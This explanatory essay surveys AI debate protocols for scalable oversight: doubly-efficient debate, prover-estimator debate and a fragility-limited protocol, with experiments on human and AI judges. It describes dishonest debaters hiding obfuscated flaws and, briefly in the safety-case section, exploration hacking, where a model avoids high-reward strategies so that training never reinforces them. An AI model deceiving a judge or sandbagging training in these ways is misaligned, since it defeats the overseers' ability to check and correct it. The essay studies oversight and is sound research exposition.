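A second debater can save the judge a great deal of reading, even if that debater has limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs much less. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

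The motivating example is a legal contract written by an AI. Every passage matters because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying lawyers to read a whole contract for a single training example would be far too expensive. In the simplest version of the protocol, as in the gate-by-gate check of a circuit, Alice writes out every step of the work and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. But here a step can also be a question to the judgment oracle, such as whether a reasonable reader would find a clause clear.

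If the work takes T steps, both honest debaters need time proportional to T log T, which is only slightly more than the work takes. The judge asks a fixed number of questions, often just one, however long the contract is. During training, the debaters answer the oracle's questions by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take human time.

This version treats human judgment as consistent, but people can disagree. If ten lawyers read the same clause, seven may call it clear and three may not. The main theorem therefore models human judgment as a noisy oracle, which answers yes to each question with some fixed probability.

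### When people disagree about a step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with a clear flaw in their methods, and analyse the rest. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment. Alice carries out the instructions one step at a time.

1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes. For one study, she says there is a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw.
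2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the result is 0.33.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer for this step is yes. Since 0.33 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed and Alice leaves it out.
4. Bob can accept the step or stop the debate. If he stops it, the judge puts this one question to the oracle many times. Alice wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

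If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the final step is the verdict.

The shared random draw solves the problem that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018, when Alice could choose the random outcomes herself. The result is completely random as long as either debater picks a number at random, so a dishonest debater gains nothing by choosing their number carefully. Alice can now lie only about the probabilities, which Bob can challenge.

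A challenge tests only whether Alice has predicted human opinion correctly. If three-quarters of raters see a flaw in a sound study, 75% is the correct prediction for her to make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real human judgment will be mistaken on some questions, and leave open whether a similar result could hold when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

### How small errors add up

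The judge can only estimate a probability, so the protocol has to allow Alice some error. She could exploit this by exaggerating slightly at every step. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses are, and each clause has a 99.85% chance of being acceptable. The whole contract then has about a 22% chance. If Alice claims 99.99% for each clause, the contract appears to have about a 90% chance. She has exaggerated by only 0.14 percentage points per clause, so if the judge tolerates errors of up to 0.17 points, Bob can't win by challenging any single clause.

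Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small changes can affect the final result. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ on every question always changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ. If K is 4, an error of one percentage point on every question changes that probability by less than four percentage points. For the contract, K can be as high as 1,000, because an error on any clause affects the conclusion.

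A majority vote is much more stable. Suppose the question is whether most of 1,001 studies support a claim, and raters say yes to each study 75% of the time. To overturn the result, Alice would have to shift the typical probability by about 25 percentage points, so K is less than 4 and stays below 4 as more studies are added.

Alice has to state her probabilities more accurately as K grows. The judge's tolerance in the proof is 1/(600K), and checking an estimate with ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many samples. The constants in the 2023 paper give the following figures for a single challenge.

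| Computation | K | Error the judge tolerates | Samples the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the answer to one question | 1 | 0.17 points | 20 million |
| Majority of many questions, each 75% yes | 4 | 0.04 points | 320 million |
| 1,000 clauses that must all pass | 1,000 | 0.0002 points | 20 trillion |

No one could ask people a question 20 million times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of samples stays the same as the computation gets longer, provided K doesn't grow, but that number can still be large. They also checked a version of the theorem with slightly different rules and constants in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. A practical version would need to tolerate much larger errors, and the guarantee as stated would no longer hold.

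For a computation of T steps, the theorem gives these costs:

| | How the cost grows |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's running time | K² × T log T |
| Judge's questions to the oracle | K² |
| Judge's running time | K² + (length of a question) × log T |

The judge saves questions only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. For the contract, K is as large as the number of clauses, so asking people about every clause would take fewer questions.

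The theorem also assumes that the computation gives the right answer more than two-thirds of the time when it uses the true oracle. If the claim is true and Alice is honest, the judge then accepts it with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false and Bob is honest, the judge accepts it with probability at most 2/5, whatever Alice does. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict raises the chance of a correct verdict to 99%.

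A user could ask a question, such as whether caffeine improves learning, without supplying the instructions. Alice would then write a plan, justify it and carry it out, and Bob could challenge a step in any of these parts. The work required is the same, not counting the effort of finding the plan.

### Whether one adviser would be enough

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions whether developers can rely on two debaters. Debate needs models with similar abilities and a real incentive to oppose each other, and one of them must tell the truth. Doubly-efficient debate answers part of this objection, since its honest debater can beat a far more powerful liar. But the theorem shows only that honesty is a winning strategy, and developers still have to train a model that finds it.

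Theorists have known for decades how a single adviser can prove the results of some very long computations to a judge who does little work. These methods need a precise mathematical description of every step, which a judgment oracle doesn't provide. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that no single-adviser method works for every computation that uses an oracle. If one bad clause in 10,000 makes a contract worthless and no opponent points to it, the judge has to check nearly every clause. Random checks are useful when the result stays correct despite a small share of wrong oracle answers, and Chen and colleagues construct single-adviser protocols for computations of this kind.

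### The price of a complete transcript

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments because Alice must write out every step. To show that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out every possible factor, she would have to write down more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Bob can show that it isn't prime with only a few thousand steps of arithmetic and a proof that his test is reliable. He can check every step of Alice's work, so he never has to guess where a flaw is.

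Honest debaters face the same requirement. If each claim in an argument splits into ten subclaims, and this continues for twelve levels, the full argument ends in a trillion small claims. In the 2018 game, the debaters would discuss only twelve of these splits. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out all trillion claims, even if she is right and Bob would have disputed only one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates the burden with an AI that submits a large change to a program. The AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

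The honest debater also has to predict human judgment very accurately. Even when K is 1, the proof has Alice estimate each probability to within about 0.08 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this may overestimate AI systems' abilities. They also say their model may leave out some of what powerful systems can do, because an AI may reach an answer quickly in a way that cannot be written out briefly enough to produce and simply enough for people to check.

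Li and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate as a solution for "a more limited class of problems". Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended by asking whether an honest debater could stay efficient without writing everything out. Later protocols let debaters split claims into subclaims again, but only in arguments that a few wrong subclaims can't overturn.

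## Protocols that limit how fragile an argument may be

In the 2018 game, Bob loses if he can't find the flaw in Alice's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025) gives him an easier job. Alice, now called the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice must then show that one of his probabilities is wrong, which she can't do if she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself.

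### Estimating instead of attacking

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a game that runs roughly as follows.

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob gives the probability that it is true. Alice says whether his figure is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. His figures can depend on one another. For example, he can say that the last subclaim is certainly false if all the others are true.
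4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with this subclaim as the current claim.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

Alice gains points by identifying inconsistencies in Bob's probabilities. Suppose he gives a claim a 20% chance, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply that it is certainly true. If Alice said that 20% was too low, she gains points in proportion to the gap of 80 percentage points. If she said it was too high, she loses the same amount. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability with the judge's answer. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round.

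This changes the debate in which Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because neither range of possible factors contains one. Bob replies that the number is certainly not prime, that each range has a 50% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one of them contains the smaller factor. His probabilities are consistent with each other. To gain, Alice would have to say which 50% is too high, but she can't factor the number either.

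Alice can't expect to gain by guessing. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice always says his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 on each of the nine true subclaims and loses 0.9 on the false one, for a total of zero.

### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can use the same reply against a correct argument. Suppose Alice's argument has 30 steps, all true and all necessary. Bob says that her conclusion is false because exactly one step is wrong, and he gives each step a 97% chance of being true. His figures are consistent with each other. Alice knows that every step is true, but Bob's figure for any single step is only about three percentage points too low.

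The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, which means that small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the conclusion. Let ε be the highest probability of error in Bob's figures for any one subclaim. A split is ρ-stable if the probability of error for the conclusion is then at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the errors coincide.

For example, suppose a drug works if most published studies are favourable, and two thirds of them are. Bob can overturn the conclusion while doubting each study as little as possible by supposing that a random quarter of the favourable studies are flawed together. He is then wrong about each favourable study with probability 25% and about the conclusion with probability 100%, so ρ is 4. For the argument with 30 necessary steps, ρ is 30.

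Bob can't gain by lying if the stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each step. Suppose ρ is 4 and Alice splits twice before the judge decides. Alice first receives 1/64 of a point times the probability Bob gave her claim, and the next three comparisons have stakes of 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If her claim is true but Bob gives it a 20% chance, she first receives 0.0125 points less than if he had given it 100%. Bob's probabilities must then match the truth at some point, or the judge will correct him.

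| Where Bob's error comes to light | How far off he is by then | Stake | Alice gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| His figures for the first set of subclaims | 0.80 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| His figures for the second set | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| The judge's answer | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Stability means that Bob can shrink his largest error by at most a factor of four at each split, while the stakes rise by the same factor. Wherever he returns to the truth, he loses four times what he saved by lying. If each split instead had 30 necessary subclaims, he would do better by lying. He could deny a true claim outright, saving about 0.016, and be off by only 1/900 when the judge answers.

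These definitions and stakes come from the July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which corrected an error in how the first version's main theorem defined stability.

In code review, a reviewer may not know which line has a bug but can see that one enormous function probably has several. If Alice claims that the 50,000-line program never deletes a file, Bob can assign low probabilities to her claims about that function. An honest Alice then needs enough tests to make her claim likely, even if Bob doubts each test.

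### What the theorem guarantees

The completeness half of the theorem assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that all her splits are ρ-stable. If she tells the truth, she gets an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points whatever Bob does, where d is the number of splits. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, this lower bound is 1/64.

The soundness guarantee is that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her average score to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. If she answers half the questions correctly, her average is at most about 1/128. Developers can therefore use her average score to tell whether training has worked. Soundness doesn't require stability, because an unstable argument may make an honest Alice lose the debate but doesn't help a dishonest one.

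However, the guarantee holds only on average over a range of questions, so Alice can lie about one question in 10,000 and lose almost none of her score. The theorem about what training should produce also has demanding conditions. To guarantee that Alice is right at least 95% of the time when ρ is 4 and d is 2, it requires her to have stable splits for all but one in 6,400 questions, and to be able to answer the subclaims for all but one in 6,400.

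Bob's winning reply also depends on Alice's strategy. The proof fixes her strategy and then constructs Bob, starting with a version that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. Each adjustment corrects his probabilities where Alice could tell them from the truth. A limited number of adjustments is enough, so the final Bob isn't much larger than Alice. But nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and developers have to hope that training finds him.

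If Alice changes her tactics, Bob may need a new strategy. This makes the debate a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) responds to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her. The number of subclaims per split also has to stay small, because the bound on Bob's size grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim.

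Bob must also have access to roughly the same knowledge as Alice. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that a much stronger Alice could probably make arguments that Bob had no defence against. He thought Alice couldn't hide things from a similar model that could see her reasoning or context.

### An attempt to train the two players

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the game, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every subclaim a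 probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou's smallest models had one billion parameters, and their models with three and eight billion did no better. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, but say their results don't refute the protocol. They kept the debates short and didn't test hidden flaws. They also trained the estimator on the correct answers to subclaims, whereas the protocol rewards it only through the game. Because the prover barely changed, the trial can't show what behavior the game's incentives would produce, and it is better evidence about the difficulty of training than about the theory.

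### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes and Christiano had described obfuscated arguments in 2020. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscation is a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

Barnes's reason was that a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had wanted to tell honest long arguments apart from dishonest ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved their examples. An honest debater whose physics argument needs 30 steps still has no guarantee of winning. Jacob Pfau, a collaborator of Irving's, asked whether it was important news that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem.

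She saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because such arguments are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. The human debaters in 2020 might have found better arguments by drawing on more independent lines of evidence. Second, a future protocol might detect whether the debaters could locate a flaw if the argument had one. For example, a mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in a proof about primality testing is wrong, but nobody can tell which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048.

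Irving agreed with Barnes's comment. His post with Brown-Cohen had already said that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, and that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. The theorem does leave Barnes's original problem open, as she says, but it does more than show how to ignore suspicious arguments, because an honest debater with a stable argument can still win.

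Brown-Cohen and Irving show that Alice can always make a stable argument if she has enough independent evidence for each claim the judge checks. She combines the evidence by majority vote. But the game doesn't test whether the evidence is independent. Ten papers may all rely on the same faulty dataset, for example, and an argument based on them could look stable when it isn't. When Alice uses this method, the protocol's safety also depends on the evidence being independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge could tell if three pieces of evidence were independent.

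Some questions may have no independent evidence. Pfau suggested testing debate on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also valid. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

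Mathematical proofs are especially hard to make stable, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, so that a computer can check them, and debate only the parts that depend on less precise evidence. This would work if most important questions can be divided this way, but nobody has shown that they can.

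### Measuring fragility

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that works for the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob's strategy no longer depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if its fractional block sensitivity, given the true answers to the subclaims, is at most ρ. Fractional block sensitivity measures how easily a few wrong subclaims can flip a conclusion.

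In the example of the social science agent, Alice defends a statistical assumption in the agent's paper. The debaters agree to accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them qualify. If 17 of those 66 don't, only 49 are left, which is less than a majority.

A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them reverses the conclusion. Any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block. To calculate the fractional block sensitivity, give every sensitive block B a weight w_B, which can't be negative, and solve this linear program:

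- Maximise the sum of all the weights w_B.
- For each subclaim, keep the combined weight of the blocks that contain it at or below 1.

The maximum total weight is the fractional block sensitivity. It is roughly the number of separate ways the argument can fail. If all 99 papers had to support the assumption, each paper would be a sensitive block by itself and could have a weight of 1, for a total of 99.

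In the majority example, the blocks overlap. If the weight is spread evenly over all blocks of 17 papers, each of the 66 supporting papers is in 17/66 of the blocks. The total weight can rise to 66/17, or about 3.9, before any paper reaches its limit. As the number of papers grows, this maximum approaches 4, because two thirds of all papers support the assumption and a sixth of all papers would have to be wrong to overturn it.

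| Papers Alice counts as support, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Fractional block sensitivity | Lowest chance that a random check finds an error if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

If Alice counts only 50 papers as support, a single error overturns the majority. Bob then has to check all 50 to be certain she is right. The last two columns are linked because the chance of finding an error is 1 divided by the fractional block sensitivity.

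Bob finds the best way to check an argument by solving a second linear program, the dual of the first. He gives each subclaim a weight so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. This minimum always equals the maximum in the first program. Bob then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

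Bob doesn't always weight the subclaims equally. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires both a majority of papers (she counts 66) and one genuine dataset. He gives the dataset a weight of 1 and each paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 4.9, so he checks the dataset about 20% of the time and each paper about 1.2% of the time. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 20% chance of picking a false subclaim, whether the problem is the dataset or the papers.

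### A round of the new debate

Before the debate starts, everyone agrees on a rule for drawing a conclusion from the subclaims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit ρ for fractional block sensitivity. Alice answers the original question. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If her answers don't lead to the conclusion she is defending, she loses.
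2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the split. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random using the weights he has calculated, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds, the judge answers the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and doesn't need to know whether any of them are true.

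People must be able to check the rule easily. For example, they must be able to see that a majority of the listed papers would justify the assumption. A rule may reject some valid splits because they are too hard to verify, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

The protocol has completeness if Alice can answer every subclaim and find splits that stay within the limit. She then passes every check, and her last answer matches the judge's, so she always wins. Unlike in doubly-efficient debate, she doesn't have to write out the whole argument. With three rounds and 99 subclaims in each, she answers 297 subclaims, whereas the full argument has 970,299 at its lowest level.

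### How often a false claim is caught

If Alice's original claim is false, she loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever she does. Li and colleagues prove this bound one round at a time.

Suppose Alice is defending a false conclusion and has passed both checks. Correct answers to the subclaims would have led to the correct conclusion, so correcting her wrong answers would reverse hers. Those wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block. Bob's weights for that block add up to at least 1, and his weights for all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer. If he does, Alice has to defend something false in the next round too. If this happens in all d rounds, the judge sees a false answer and Alice loses. The chance of this is at least (1/ρ)^d.

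If ρ is 4 and d is 3, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. This is low, but developers can repeat the debate with new random choices. After about 295 runs, the chance that Alice has won every time is below 1%. The judge will have answered about 295 questions, whereas checking every lowest-level subclaim would require people to check 970,299. Another round would multiply the number of runs by about four and the number of lowest-level subclaims by 99.

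The saving mostly disappears if arguments are fragile. If Alice could count 50 of 99 papers as support at every split, ρ would have to be 50, and a three-round debate would catch a false claim with probability as low as 1 in 125,000. It would then take about 576,000 runs to get Alice's chance of escaping detection below 1%.

These figures assume that the judge never makes a mistake. An honest Alice would then win every run, so a single loss would be enough to reject her claim. If the judge answered just 1% of the final questions wrongly at random, an honest Alice would win all 295 runs only about 5% of the time. Developers would have to count losses instead of rejecting her claim after one. They could expect about three losses from an honest Alice and as few as seven from a dishonest one, so they would need more runs to tell the two apart reliably.

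Under the protocol's assumptions, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither can do better by cheating, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, but they haven't trained any models.

| | Prover-estimator debate | The protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob does | Estimates how likely each subclaim is | Measures fragility and picks a subclaim |
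| Who chooses the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| When soundness holds | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Bob's strategy | Depends on Alice's | Is the same against any opponent |
| A correct but fragile argument | May lose | Loses immediately |

The last row shows that Barnes's objection also applies to the new protocol. An honest Alice whose argument needs 30 steps loses if the limit is 4, even if she and Bob both know that every step is true. Li and colleagues consider the limit natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many uncertain judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. This is a good reason to distrust a long chain of judgments about social science, but it is less convincing for a mathematical proof, where each step can be almost certain.

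### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can accept more fragile arguments with the same number of questions, if asking questions is the only way to learn about human judgment. Suppose every split in an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Bob and the judge together must then ask at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ questions to reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99% reliability, they need at least 63 questions. The new protocol uses about 295, less than five times that minimum.

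The proof favors Bob and the judge by assuming that Bob is honest, that both see the full argument, and that they can choose each question based on earlier answers. But a fragile argument has many nearly separate ways of failing, and they can't ask many questions about all of them. In the top split, at least one sensitive block gets, on average, at most 1/ρ of their questions. Within each subclaim in that block, at least one sensitive block of the next split gets at most 1/ρ of the questions about that subclaim, again on average. After d levels, they ask an average of at most m/ρᵈ of their m questions about some set of lowest-level subclaims.

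Now suppose people would have given the opposite answers to exactly those subclaims. The conclusion is reversed, but Bob and the judge usually see the same answers as before and give the same verdict, which is wrong in one of the two cases. The minimum applies to each argument, so a protocol can't avoid it by doing well on most arguments and badly on a few. The minimum holds only if every lowest-level subclaim depends on a different question. If 99 necessary subclaims all depended on the same question, one answer would settle them all.

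The minimum includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it applies to the total work of checking, even when people do very little of that work, as in doubly-efficient debate.

The result assumes that human judgment is a black box, where the answer to one question needn't reveal anything about the answer to another. Li and colleagues conclude that theorists must drop or weaken this assumption if they want debate to handle more fragile arguments. In other areas of computer science, methods that use information about how a computation works can verify far more than methods that can only query its results. Applying those methods here would require being able to "read the code" behind human judgment, which Li and colleagues think is implausible.

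They hope that a weaker assumption about human judgment might be enough. They also suggest that a protocol could make better use of Bob, who can often solve the same problems as Alice but in theirs only measures fragility and picks subclaims at random. This is close to Barnes's second hope, since a protocol that used Bob's knowledge might accept a fragile argument when he would know where to find any flaw in it.

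## What debate experiments have found

The proofs about debate rest on assumptions about real debaters and judges that only experiments can test. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out these assumptions in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this sketch, an AI company has an agent do research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question, let it work for about 12 hours, receive a paper and reset the datacentre.

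The sketch argues that debate training would make almost all of the agent's answers correct, and that a few wrong ones couldn't do unacceptable harm in such a confined setting. It needs four things to be true:

- People, or a model that imitates them, judge the small claims at the end of a debate well enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but mistakes that keep favouring the same kind of answer won't.
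- The debaters try out their best moves during training. Exploration hacking is when a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it.
- The protocol solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. UK AISI had prover-estimator debate in mind, which is useful only for stable arguments.
- Training continues while the agent is in use, so that its answers don't get worse when the questions change.

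UK AISI didn't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument using debate. Most earlier experiments had used one reading-comprehension dataset and short, simple debates. Nearly all experiments since then have tested the first assumption by measuring how often a judge is right after a debate.

### What consultancy measures

Early trials with language models gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022, according to Carro and colleagues, that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when human experts argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), hid the story from the judges and used more persuasive AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy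 and 60% alone. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When the experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task, but they did not consistently do better with debate than without help.

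A randomly assigned consultant defends a false answer in half the sessions, so this baseline measures how often the judge accepts false answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. It must therefore have accepted at least 44% of the false answers, even if it accepted every true one. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described an earlier AI judge that agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. That judge must have accepted at least about 80% of the false answers, which limits its accuracy to about 60%.

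Debate has an advantage over the consultant baseline, because even a gullible judge has to choose between the two sides. The 2024 self-play study therefore trained its judge on people's verdicts until it no longer favoured the consultant. Michael reported that even with this judge, debate was the only method in which stronger AI advisers made the judge significantly more accurate. A stricter comparison is with a judge who sees the proposed answers but no arguments for them.

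Consultancy also needs an AI that can argue convincingly for a wrong answer. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes experiments in which people with no programming experience had to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. AI models advised them and argued for the wrong output half the time. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were too bad at arguing for wrong answers to easy questions.

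### People judging unfamiliar claims

Carro and colleagues tested human judgment in five experiments with 507 people recruited online. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy experiment, the judge had a single adviser and could ask it questions.

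| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after reading or questioning | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gain in the second row is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests), but all four groups that read debates improved, and the consultancy group did not.

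The effect may be smaller than it looks. The percentages in the second row are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. These judges happened to start well below 50%, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The gap of about nine percentage points between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

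Judges who felt sure after a debate were right more often. Among people who had read a debate about the point in question, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of the judgments met that threshold. This fits Bowman's suggestion that debate could be useful even if many debates end without a verdict.

Carro and colleagues also combined individual judgments into group votes. Groups were right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% after them, or 46% and 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Group discussion added almost nothing to what people had learned from the debate. The votes reuse data from the experiments in the table, so they aren't independent evidence that debate helps.

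### AI models judging the same claims

Language models are much cheaper judges than people, and training needs far more verdicts than people could supply. Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments in which weaker models judged the same debates, and collected over 75,000 decisions. The table shows the results for models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant |
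|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

GPT-5.2's gain was barely significant (p = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4's loss fell just short of significance (p = 0.068), so neither is strong evidence. Most of these models already knew the facts, so a debate could not help them much. The clearest result is for Gemma, a small model that picked the right statement nearly three-quarters of the time before reading the debate and only about half the time afterward.

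To imitate the people who started with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if its belief was true (91% to 93%) and less accurate if it was false (13% to 8%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy across both kinds of belief rose from 50% to 60%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that keeps a false belief may just be following the instruction to hold it.

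Panels of AI judges did not reliably fix these errors. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while the only judge with a wrong answer did so 18% of the time. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in panels of seven judges drawn from five models and given varied personas. Copies of the same model share its weaknesses, so adding more copies doesn't correct them.

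### Checking code and puzzles

The judges in these experiments chose between two statements, one of which was always true. But when a judge checks an AI's work, every proposed answer may be wrong. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters write their own solutions, and the judge could accept both, one or neither.

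Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, using programming problems from a corrected version of BigCodeBench and puzzles about patterns in coloured grids from ARC-AGI. GPT-5-nano judged arguments by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged arguments by Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 conditions, about the same in four and better in one. Judges who saw only the proposed solutions did as well as or better than judges of debates in nearly every condition.

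The judges went wrong mainly by accepting bad solutions. In coding tasks where two copies of GPT-5-mini each proposed a solution, the judge accepted wrong solutions at these rates:

| What the judge saw | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|
| The two solutions only | 30% |
| Two separate consultants | 39% |
| A debate between the two | 90% |

When both solutions were wrong, the judge gave the right verdict 62% of the time with consultants and 11% of the time with debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. Compared with showing the solutions alone, debate changed 21% of the verdicts, and 76% of those changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

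Debate beat consultancy only on ARC-AGI, when GPT-5-mini wrote four versions of each speech and used the one with the highest score. The judge was right 80% of the time with debate and 75% with consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako saw this as a hint that training debaters might make them more useful to the judge.

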